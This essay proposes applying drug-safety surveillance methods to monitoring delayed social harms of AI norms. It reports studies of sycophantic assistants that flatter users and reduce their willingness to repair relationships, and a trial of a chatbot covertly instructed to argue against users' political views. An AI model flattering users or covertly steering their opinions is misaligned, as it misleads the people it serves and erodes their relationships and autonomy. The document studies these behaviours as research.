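# Drug safety surveillance as a model for detecting delayed harms of AI norms

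## Drug safety surveillance and AI norms

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harms from medicines, especially after approval. Regulators, companies and doctors practise it because pre-approval trials cannot reveal every harm. These trials generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). They tend to leave out the youngest and oldest patients and people with several illnesses, and they end long before many patients stop taking the drug.

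The values and policies that people spread through AI systems pose a similar problem. A developer can test an assistant for weeks before release and still not learn how its way of giving advice affects friendships over five years. Several groups have proposed using methods from drug safety to monitor AI systems after release, mostly for hospital software. Whether these methods would also work for slow social harms depends on how drug surveillance operates and on what the AI equivalent of the drug would be.

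### From trial to warning

A new drug goes through trials, first in small groups and then in larger ones, before a regulator approves it. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms through systems that governments set up after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. Analysts search the reports for patterns. When a pattern looks real, epidemiologists compare people who took the drug with people who did not. If the comparison supports the link, the regulator can change the label, restrict who may take the drug or withdraw it from sale.

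Semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a recent example of surveillance after approval. In the summer of 2024, Danish authorities began to receive reports of patients on the drug who had developed NAION, a condition of the optic nerve that causes sudden loss of vision, usually in one eye. Each case was an adverse event, meaning any harmful occurrence after exposure, whether or not the exposure caused it. Diabetes, high blood pressure and severe overweight all raise the risk of NAION (Danish Medicines Agency, *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*, 2025). People take semaglutide because they have diabetes or are overweight, so some of these patients would have lost vision anyway.

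An adverse event counts as an adverse reaction once somebody suspects or knows that the drug caused it. A signal is information about the drug, rather than any single patient, that suggests a new causal link or a new aspect of a known one and is strong enough to justify checking. For semaglutide, the signal drew on the reports and two large studies of Danish health registers, and the Danish agency urged the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to open a review. The committee announced in EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 2-5 June 2025* (2025) that NAION is a very rare side effect, which may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people, and that patients who develop it should stop treatment. EMA published the new product information on 30 September 2025, more than a year after the first Danish reports.

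Nobody settled the matter before approval because the added risk is so small. Large studies of adults with type 2 diabetes found roughly double the risk, or about one additional case per 10,000 person-years of treatment, according to Eyewire's *EMA review finds rare risk of vision loss associated with semaglutide medicines*. At that rate, giving the drug to 3,000 people for a year would produce an average of 0.3 additional cases, so about three in four such trials would see no additional case. Trial data did point slightly toward a higher risk, but such a small difference means little until somebody knows which condition to look for.

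Many suspected side effects are never confirmed. The US regulator also had reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in patients taking semaglutide and similar drugs, 265 of them since 2010 according to a Reuters count cited in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The FDA (2026) investigated, found no increased risk, and asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from their labels. That warning was based on experience with older weight-loss medicines, not on these reports. The number of reports therefore does little to establish whether a drug causes harm. Denmark had 28 reports of NAION when EMA's committee confirmed the link, while the 265 reports in the American database led to no confirmed harm.

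### What counts as an AI norm

An AI norm is a value, rule or default that developers or users adopt for how AI systems behave, or a policy that people adopt through those systems. Norms arise in at least three ways. The way a norm arises matters because, unlike a drug, a norm may have no name, manufacturer or approval date.

AI norms are easiest to identify when a developer writes them down. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, which it uses in training. A few of its rules are absolute, such as the ban on helping to create biological weapons. Others are defaults that users or businesses can adjust. For example, Claude suggests professional help when someone discusses personal struggles, but a user who only wants to vent can turn that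 off if there are no signs of risk. Askell and colleagues observe that Claude's choices about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", since many people with different needs send much the same message, and they recommend imagining 1,000 different senders. One decision about how to answer therefore reaches a whole population, much as one formulation of a drug does.

Training can also produce a default that nobody wrote. Developers tune models partly on users' reactions, and users like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that this positive feedback can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. Such a default may contradict the written rule. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, but the accompanying announcement,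 *Claude's new constitution*, acknowledges the gap between intention and reality. Finding out which norms users actually encounter therefore requires measuring behaviour as well as reading the guidance.

People also reach policies and moral conclusions with AI help and then apply them themselves. A school board might settle its discipline code after weeks of consulting an assistant, or many people might separately reach the same view of what adult children owe their parents. The conclusion need not appear in any developer's guidance, and changing the model would not remove it from the people who now hold it. Askell and colleagues give Claude a reason for restraint here: it talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, including a homogenisation of opinion.

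### The supportive default

The supportive default can serve as a test case throughout. Under this norm, an assistant backs the user's account of a personal conflict. For example, when a user describes a quarrel with their sister, the assistant replies that the user's anger makes sense and that the sister overstepped.

There are decent reasons to adopt this norm. The assistant has heard only one side and cannot check it, the user is an adult who knows the family, and a lecture from a machine would be presumptuous. Anthropic's constitution also includes respect for people's decisions about their own lives, alongside a warning against sycophancy. Many users also like being affirmed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one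 challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

The fear is that people who keep hearing that they were right may slowly get worse at apologising, seeing the other side and mending a relationship after a fight.

Experiments support part of this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a real conflict from their past. After one eight-turn chat, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.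 They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Those are effects on stated intentions after a single conversation. A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing for slow harm. In it, 1,364 people either discussed personal dilemmas with an assigned assistant over 12 sessions or had no assistant. Users of the affirming assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more or reduce their perspective-taking.

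That null result conflicts with the findings of Cheng's team, and the choice of comparison may explain some of the difference. In the written scenarios that Cheng's team used alongside live chats, the alternative reply sided with an online consensus against the participant, so part of the measured gap could reflect the benefit of hearing disagreement rather than the harm of hearing agreement. Ibrahim's team compared affirmation with neutrality. Neither team followed people for long enough to see whether their ability to repair relationships declined, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not know whether their effects would grow or level off over months or years. The long-term harm of the supportive default is therefore a hypothesis with some early evidence behind it. Surveillance systems exist to check such hypotheses, but this one would be hard to check because people don't report a change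 of a fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale the way they report sudden blindness in one eye.

### Why delay matters

A familiar argument for adopting values in AI systems step by step, instead of settling them all at once, is that people are probably wrong about some of them and will want to change course. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their own document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect" and intend to revise it. They want humans to be able to find and correct a model's flaws before they proliferate, and they hold that humanity can make many mistakes in this transition as long as none are irrecoverable.

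The argument rests on a condition about time. Suppose a harm takes a time *L* to appear after people adopt a norm (its latency), investigators need a further time *D* to notice and confirm it, and people can still undo the change until a time *W* after adoption. Going step by step protects them from that harm only if

*L* + *D* < *W*.

For semaglutide, *D* alone was more than a year, even though the injury was sudden and diagnosable and the country had excellent health registers. The time between steps also matters. If a developer revises its assistant every six months and a harm takes three years to surface, six more revisions will have followed by then, and investigators will have trouble working out which revision caused it.

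The ease of changing software does not mean that *W* must be very long. Balendran and colleagues note that AI systems are inherently easier to update than medicines, but an update does not undo a model's effects on people. Someone who has spent years losing the habit of apologising does not get it back with the next update, and the sister may have stopped calling. Norms can also pass from one model to the next. Claude helps to construct training data from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can use that material to train later versions, so a mistake in the document could outlast the model in which it first appeared.

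A second reply is that gradual adoption is at least no worse than fixing values at once, because people can still go back. This seems partly right, but that option helps little if nobody ever has grounds to use it, and a run of apparently harmless steps may encourage people to take bigger ones.

### Algorithmovigilance

The idea of extending drug surveillance to algorithms can be traced to Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who was then head of the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis. In a talk reported by Healthcare Innovation, he recalled proposing "algorithmovigilance" at a meeting of health system researchers in Portland when the unintended consequences of machine learning came up. He also said in the talk that even the last drug trials before approval, with thousands of patients, miss adverse events. His 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open* made the term more widely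 known. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) defines it as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. The commentary was prompted by a study of bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression, and Embí's main worry was that an algorithm's performance changes with new data, settings and users.

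Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into five principles, each with a counterpart in drug safety.

| Principle | For medicines | For clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger, more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates; studies of the effect on staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Reports from patients, clinicians and companies to public databases | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with its version and the sequence of events |
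| Data standardisation | A shared dictionary of medical terms | Shared terms for data, models and evaluation |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug, or giving it again, to see whether the event resolves or returns | Reproducing the error; testing the system's components separately |
| Dissemination | Leaflets and product summaries that list side effects by frequency | A similar document for each system; a public database of known harms |

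They add in a single sentence that the same ideas apply beyond healthcare, but everything they work out in detail concerns hospitals. The term has remained mostly medical since then. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint from November 2026, treats the term as established and applies it to another clinical system.

Proposals for general-purpose AI borrow from drug safety more loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and cites the medical systems as precedents. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats drug surveillance as the right model for monitoring the capabilities of deployed systems, rather than their values. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) comes closest to addressing the supportive default. It proposes continuous monitoring of accumulating harms, such as dependency and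 the replacement of human company, with separate baselines for adolescents and adults.

In one respect, drugs are a better guide to monitoring AI norms than clinical algorithms are. The causal tests that Balendran and colleagues propose start from an error, such as a missed diagnosis, which engineers can reproduce and trace to a component. An assistant that follows the supportive default makes no such error. It does what its developers or training set it to do, and any harm comes from its working as intended, just as a medicine can injure a patient at the normal dose.

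In other respects the step is harder than anything in the clinical literature. A hospital can eventually compare an algorithm's diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have, but researchers have no such check on whether the user or the sister was in the right. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about affirmation generally, which researchers cannot easily verify against any external truth. The injured party also may not be a user. If the user never apologises, the sister suffers much of the harm, and she may not know that an assistant was involved.

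## Staged testing before release

Drug companies first test a new medicine on a few dozen people and enlarge the group only if the results are acceptable. A seriously harmful drug therefore injures few people before somebody stops the trial. Regulators divide testing into phases, the last of which comes after approval.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | Several months |
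| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are its commoner side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Does it beat a placebo or an existing treatment, and what harms appear in a more varied group? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years |
| 4 | What happens in ordinary use? | Thousands or more | No fixed limit |

The phase 1 figures come from the FDA, and MedShadow's *Clinical research phase studies* repeats the agency's figures for phase 3. About a third of drugs that enter phase 2 move on to phase 3. The whole route to approval can take up to ten years, according to the Merck Manual.

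### Approval before the evidence is complete

Regulators sometimes do not want to wait for the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial that counts deaths may run for years, while a scan shows within months whether tumours have shrunk. Tumour size can serve as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. The regulator approves the drug based on the surrogate, and the company promises to complete further studies once the drug is on sale. In the United States, this route is called accelerated approval. The European Union has a similar route, conditional marketing authorisation, which companies must renew every year.

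Companies often fail to complete promised follow-up studies on time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies of these drugs, and after five years they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

Research on the supportive default already relies on surrogates. It measures users' stated willingness to apologise, on a seven-point scale, in place of long-term outcomes such as whether a user and their sister are still speaking three years later. The experiments so far have not shown how well the ratings predict those outcomes.

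Regulators also watch new drugs more closely than old ones. In Britain and the EU, the leaflet of a new medicine carries an inverted black triangle. The triangle typically stays for five years, according to MHRA's *Find product information about medicines* (2026), a guide from the British medicines regulator, but it can stay longer if the company has yet to provide studies the regulator required. GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* requires British doctors to report every suspected reaction to a medicine with a triangle, however mild, but only serious ones to other medicines. Only 51% of survey respondents said they had seen the symbol, according to a 2019 European Commission report quoted in EUPATI's *Medicines under additional monitoring*, a training page for patients.

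If a developer replaces its AI assistant every six months, a five-year triangle on each version would never come off, and users would soon stop noticing it. Marking the norm makes more sense. The developer could post a notice that the assistant has recently begun to take the user's side in personal conflicts, and ask users to report anything odd. But this requires somebody to know that the norm has changed, which is doubtful when the change came out of training and nobody wrote it down.

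### The rule of three

Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. The drug may still cause it. If the true rate is *p* per person and one person's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of seeing no cases at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with an empty result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

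*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular injury, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them could still be injured. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000, the highest rate in the range the EMA gave for sudden vision loss with semaglutide, requires a trial of about 30,000 people with no cases.

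These bounds are too low, because *n* should count only people who took the drug long enough for the harm to appear. If half of the 3,000 received a placebo, the bound rises to 1 in 500. If only 100 people stayed on the drug for a full year, the bound for harms that need a year of treatment is 3 in 100. The bounds also don't apply to kinds of patients the trial left out.

The rule is of limited use for the supportive default, since the count will never be zero. People fall out with their sisters whether or not they use AI. Investigators would have to detect a change in how often a common event occurs, which requires a comparison group and a great many people.

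### Testing an assistant

AI developers have rough counterparts to the drug phases, though they mostly choose the order and the pass marks themselves.

Before release, developers and outside researchers run evaluations, in which they send a model prepared prompts and score the replies. Cheng and colleagues used 11,587 prompts and, among replies that took an explicit position on the user's action, calculated the share that endorsed it. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average. An evaluation like this could reveal that an assistant follows the supportive default even if its developer never intended it. Because it involves no users, it measures how strongly the assistant follows the norm, not how the norm affects people. This makes it closer to a laboratory assay of a tablet than to a phase 1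 trial, which tests the drug in people.

In a limited rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and watches complaints, ratings and usage before releasing it to everyone. This works well for faults that annoy people, but less well for the supportive default, which people like. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the alternatives. A rollout that relies on ratings could therefore favour the harmful version. OpenAI had this problem with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

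Randomised user experiments come closest to phases 2 and 3 of drug trials. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and compare the outcomes. Two such experiments show how much the results depend on the design.

### One conversation about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people online for their live-chat experiment and screened out 881, mostly because they could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four types, such as leaving someone out or meddling in somebody else's business. After attention checks, 800 remained. The experiment used two assistants, both running on GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been in the conflict and whether they should apologise, do something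 to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

The sycophantic group scored about one point higher on feeling they were right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and about half a point lower on willingness to make amends (0.22 to 0.75), a relative drop of about 10%. The drops were larger, 28% and 21%, in two further experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a single reply. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. Telling readers that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

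Because people were randomly assigned, the replies very likely caused these differences. But the live chats, like the written scenarios, compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng's team did not include a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

The experiment would also have been hard to extend. At the end, the researchers told every participant that they had assigned the assistant's stance and that it was not a real judgement. Research ethics calls for that disclosure, but anyone who followed the participants for a year afterwards would be studying people who had been warned.

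*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports on 1,500 people who received AI advice across 30 kinds of decision, including moral ones. The AI was measurably sycophantic, yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Flattering advice may therefore be worse than frank advice but still leave people less one-sided than they were before. It is less clear whether this holds for a quarrel with a sister, where the AI has only the user's account to draw on.

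### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran something closer to a phase 3 trial. They built their own chatbot platform, invited 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, and ended up with 3,160 participants, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment started. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups:

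- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted.
- Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

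Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers recast one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation.

The gap arose partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested discussion topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered it. A passing remark is probably also a weak treatment. Among people who received the argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more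 chances to raise the topic moved no further than the rest.

The supportive default differs from covert political persuasion on both counts. A user who describes a quarrel supplies the opening, and the affirmation can fill the whole reply. The dose within a relevant conversation is therefore likely to resemble the one in Cheng's experiment, but the average dose across all users is low. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. A trial of ordinary users would dilute any harm to the few who bring every argument to an assistant, because everyone else would be unharmed. To measure the effect on heavy users, the trial would need to enrol them separately.

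### How many people a small effect needs

Velez and colleagues found a one-point change, but the interval around it includes zero, so the result is consistent with either a one-point effect or no effect. A simple calculation shows how large a trial would have to be to distinguish the two.

Take two groups of *n* people each, and an outcome that about half of them report, such as having made up after their last quarrel. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

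√(0.5 × 0.5/*n* + 0.5 × 0.5/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*).

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Researchers usually also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, and this requires the true difference *d* to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. So *d* must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

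*n* = 2.80² × 0.5/*d*².

Detecting a one-percentage-point change (*d* = 0.01) requires about 39,000 people per group, or 78,000 in all, which is 26 times the size of the largest typical phase 3 trial. A change that small would still matter, because one percent of 100 million users is a million people.

Better measurement reduces the number of people needed. Velez's team had asked the same people about basic income several times before the experiment and adjusted for their answers. This lowered the standard error to 1.36 points, from the roughly 2 points the simple formula gives for their sample. With the same adjustment, detecting a one-point effect would take about 37,000 people in total. Recruiting them would take about 72 million emails if voters accepted invitations at the same rate.

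A large AI company could easily enrol that many users, but measuring the outcome would be harder. The company records whether people return to the assistant, not whether they have made up with their sisters. To find that out, it would have to ask them repeatedly and keep them answering.

The same arithmetic limits what a null result can show. With 400 people per group, as in Cheng's live chats, a trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The preprint's target is 0.1, which by the standard formula requires nearly 1,600 people per group. The effects that Cheng's team found were larger, so this limit doesn't undermine them, but a trial with 400 people per group that found nothing could still have missed a harm large enough to matter.

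### Small effects and growing effects

Enlarging a trial helps with an effect that is small and stays small. It is an expensive way to look for one that is small now and large later. Suppose the supportive default lowers the share of users who make up after a quarrel by a quarter of a percentage point every month. The number of people needed per group then depends mostly on when the researchers look:

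| Time since the start | Difference between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 points | About 157,000 |
| 1 year | 3 points | About 4,400 |
| 5 years | 15 points | Fewer than 200 |

When an effect grows steadily, doubling the length of a trial cuts the number of participants needed to detect it to a quarter. A trial that ends before a harm appears cannot detect it, however many participants it has.

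The evidence on whether effects grow over time is mixed and covers only weeks. Velez's team surveyed participants weekly and saw no upward trend. They had planned a second final survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small. Dropping it was sensible if effects only fade, as one did in their pilot, where a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. But without that survey, the study had no way to detect effects that appeared later.

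Other effects have lasted. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to using AI. The estimate was larger by then (0.16 against 0.10), though the study is too small to show that the effect grew. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, most of what participants reported after each session stayed flat or declined slightly. The exception was how well they felt the assistant understood them, which rose, and rose faster with the affirming assistant. If that feeling draws people away from their friends, measurement should continue beyond three weeks.

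### The case for drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator demands more evidence than the firm would want for itself. A firm with further products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

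Supporters of such a regime for AI stress these incentives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they cannot sell anything without approval, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. The argument is especially strong for the supportive default. Users like it and keep coming back, so a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a trial that might count against that default. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require audits of sycophancy before release.

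Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug model fits the most advanced AI systems, for three reasons. A drug remains the same molecule from trial to pharmacy, while other companies can retrain an AI model or build it into new products after its developer has tested it. Drug regulators also largely know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, which has established measurements and decades of data behind it. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Finally, regulators can see that a drug trial is taking place, but a laboratory may develop a model without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell do not take these problems as proof that approval cannot work. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required companies to prove effectiveness only from 1962.

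An approval regime without settled tests has its own problems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a White House executive order has already created something like an "FDA for AI" in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks over safety concerns and then returned with new guardrails. According to Cato, nobody knows what made it too dangerous to release or what would make such a model safe enough.

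Doubt about unknown harms is a weaker objection to testing the supportive default than to approval of AI in general, because researchers already have a specific harm to look for, a way to score the norm and a workable experiment. A regulator could require a developer to report how often its assistant endorses users' actions and to run a randomised comparison with a neutral version for a few months. The comparison would detect a harm of the size Cheng's team measured, if that harm persists in ordinary use. It would miss a harm that builds over years, so any approval would have to depend on later studies. The fact that only 26 of the 85 commitments were fulfilled suggests that approval should lapse unless the developer delivers those studies.

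The doubt about what to regulate is harder to answer. A business can instruct the same model to be blunt or soothing, and the next version may behave differently from the one that passed. When people reach a moral conclusion with an assistant's help and spread it themselves, the conclusion is not a product that any company could submit for testing. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, addresses a related difficulty, that many of AI's harms depend on context and may become apparent only after release. It emphasizes collecting reports of harm from developers and users. Reporting would at first be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events, so reports of a gradual harm, such as a friendship slowly cooling, would be voluntary.

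## Collecting reports of suspected harm

Once a drug is on sale, nobody follows most of the people who take it, so regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports. These are unsolicited accounts of suspected reactions, and the person reporting does not need proof that the drug caused the reaction. The AI equivalent would be a user, or someone close to one, telling the developer or a public body that an assistant seems to have done harm.

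### From symptom to database entry

Suppose a Danish man who takes semaglutide wakes up with dim vision in one eye. His eye doctor diagnoses NAION. His diabetes could explain it, but she asks about his medicines, wonders whether semaglutide, the newest one, caused it, and fills in the medicines agency's online form. A valid report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

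Agency staff check whether anyone has already reported the case and translate the doctor's description into terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. This lets analysts count similar cases together, but it loses some detail. For example, New Zealanders complained of "brain zaps" after changing antidepressants. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) had to count these as "electrical shock sensations" because the national database had no closer term.

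The Danish agency sends the coded report to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, and a copy goes on to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database in Uppsala, Sweden. An American report would go to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which uses the same dictionary and an international record format. The FDA is now merging FAERS into a single database for all the products it regulates. That database opened on 11 March 2026, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing for drug companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases.

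Many reports are incomplete. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) collects studies that measured this. The time between starting the drug and the first symptom was missing from 17.5% of 824 serious reports in Catalonia and could not be determined for 14.9% of more than 8,000 reports in Japan. Without that interval, an analyst cannot tell whether a reaction began days or years after the patient started the drug.

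### Four conditions for a report

For the man's lost vision to reach the database, somebody had to notice the harm, link it to the drug, think it worth reporting and actually send the report. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the share of harms that end up in the database is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

Even odds at every step would leave about 6%, since 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

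The best-known estimate of real reporting is about as low. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for more serious ones, but in hospitals it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions.

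This 94% is a share of the reactions that researchers found, so it leaves out any harm that nobody recognised as a drug reaction, even during an intensive search. For slow harms that look like ordinary bad luck, the share that goes unreported could be even higher.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually caused by a drug, should be hard to miss because the skin comes away in sheets and many patients end up in burn units. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues found that Canada's national programme had received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000, compared with 674 hospital cases, a reporting rate of 4%.

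The 674 is an estimate, however. Hospitals recorded 4,349 admissions under a broader diagnostic code, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of these patients had the disease. Mittmann and colleagues themselves quote an incidence of 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year, which would mean only about 70 to 230 cases in six years in a country of 30 million. Burn centres counted 250, which looks more plausible. Even on that count, only 10% of cases of this life-threatening reaction were reported. Some hospitals report a much larger share. At one Australian hospital, according to Aung and colleagues, staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

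A low reporting rate is less of a problem when the harm is rare and distinctive. A few dozen cases of sudden vision loss, as in Denmark, can stand out in a database where a few dozen complaints of tiredness would not.

### Why people stay silent

In 1976, William Inman, a British drug safety physician, listed clinicians' reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance came up in 86.2% of them. This included failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing how to report it and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, came up in 84.6%.

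Those are shares of studies, and the shares of clinicians are lower. On average, 37.8% of respondents gave a reason classed as ignorance, and 33.3% gave one classed as lethargy. About a third thought it nearly impossible to establish that a particular drug had caused a reaction, and about a quarter lacked confidence or feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion.

These attitudes reduce reporting of some harms more than others. In a survey that Aung and colleagues cite, physicians said they had not reported reactions because these were already well known (75.6%), too trivial (71.1%) or of uncertain cause (66.3%). In an Australian study of 555 reactions that clinicians had reported, 73.7% were unpredictable, often involving the immune system, and 23.1% were predictable extensions of the drug's normal effects. All other types, including the effects of long-term use, made up about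 3%.

Patients can report without going through a doctor. EU legislation gave them that right throughout the Union in 2012, but in 2014 they still supplied only 9% of reports, according to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). The paper found just 13 studies of why patients do not report. The most common reason, found in ten of those studies, was again ignorance. For patients, this includes not knowing that they could report. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job. Patients with more education were more likely to report.

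Patients' reports describe how a reaction affects daily life in more detail than clinicians' reports, which concentrate on medical facts. A reporting system for AI norms would need that kind of detail. It would also depend heavily on users, because most people who consult an assistant about a quarrel have no professional overseeing how they use it.

### Publicity and novelty

News coverage can multiply reports of suspected harm without any change in the drug. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill and colleagues counted an average of 6 reports a month about the generic in the five months before the press covered it. The average rose to 25.5 during a run of newspaper articles about patients who felt worse, and to 79 during the four months when television news broadcast four items about it. Reports of suicidal thoughts,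 which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Afterwards the total fell back to roughly its old level.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect come to feel it or blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. The New Zealand authorities said the two versions were pharmaceutically identical. But the coverage may instead have prompted people to report symptoms they already had, and the counts alone are not enough to rule this out. Reports of dizziness also rose, though the broadcasts had not mentioned it.

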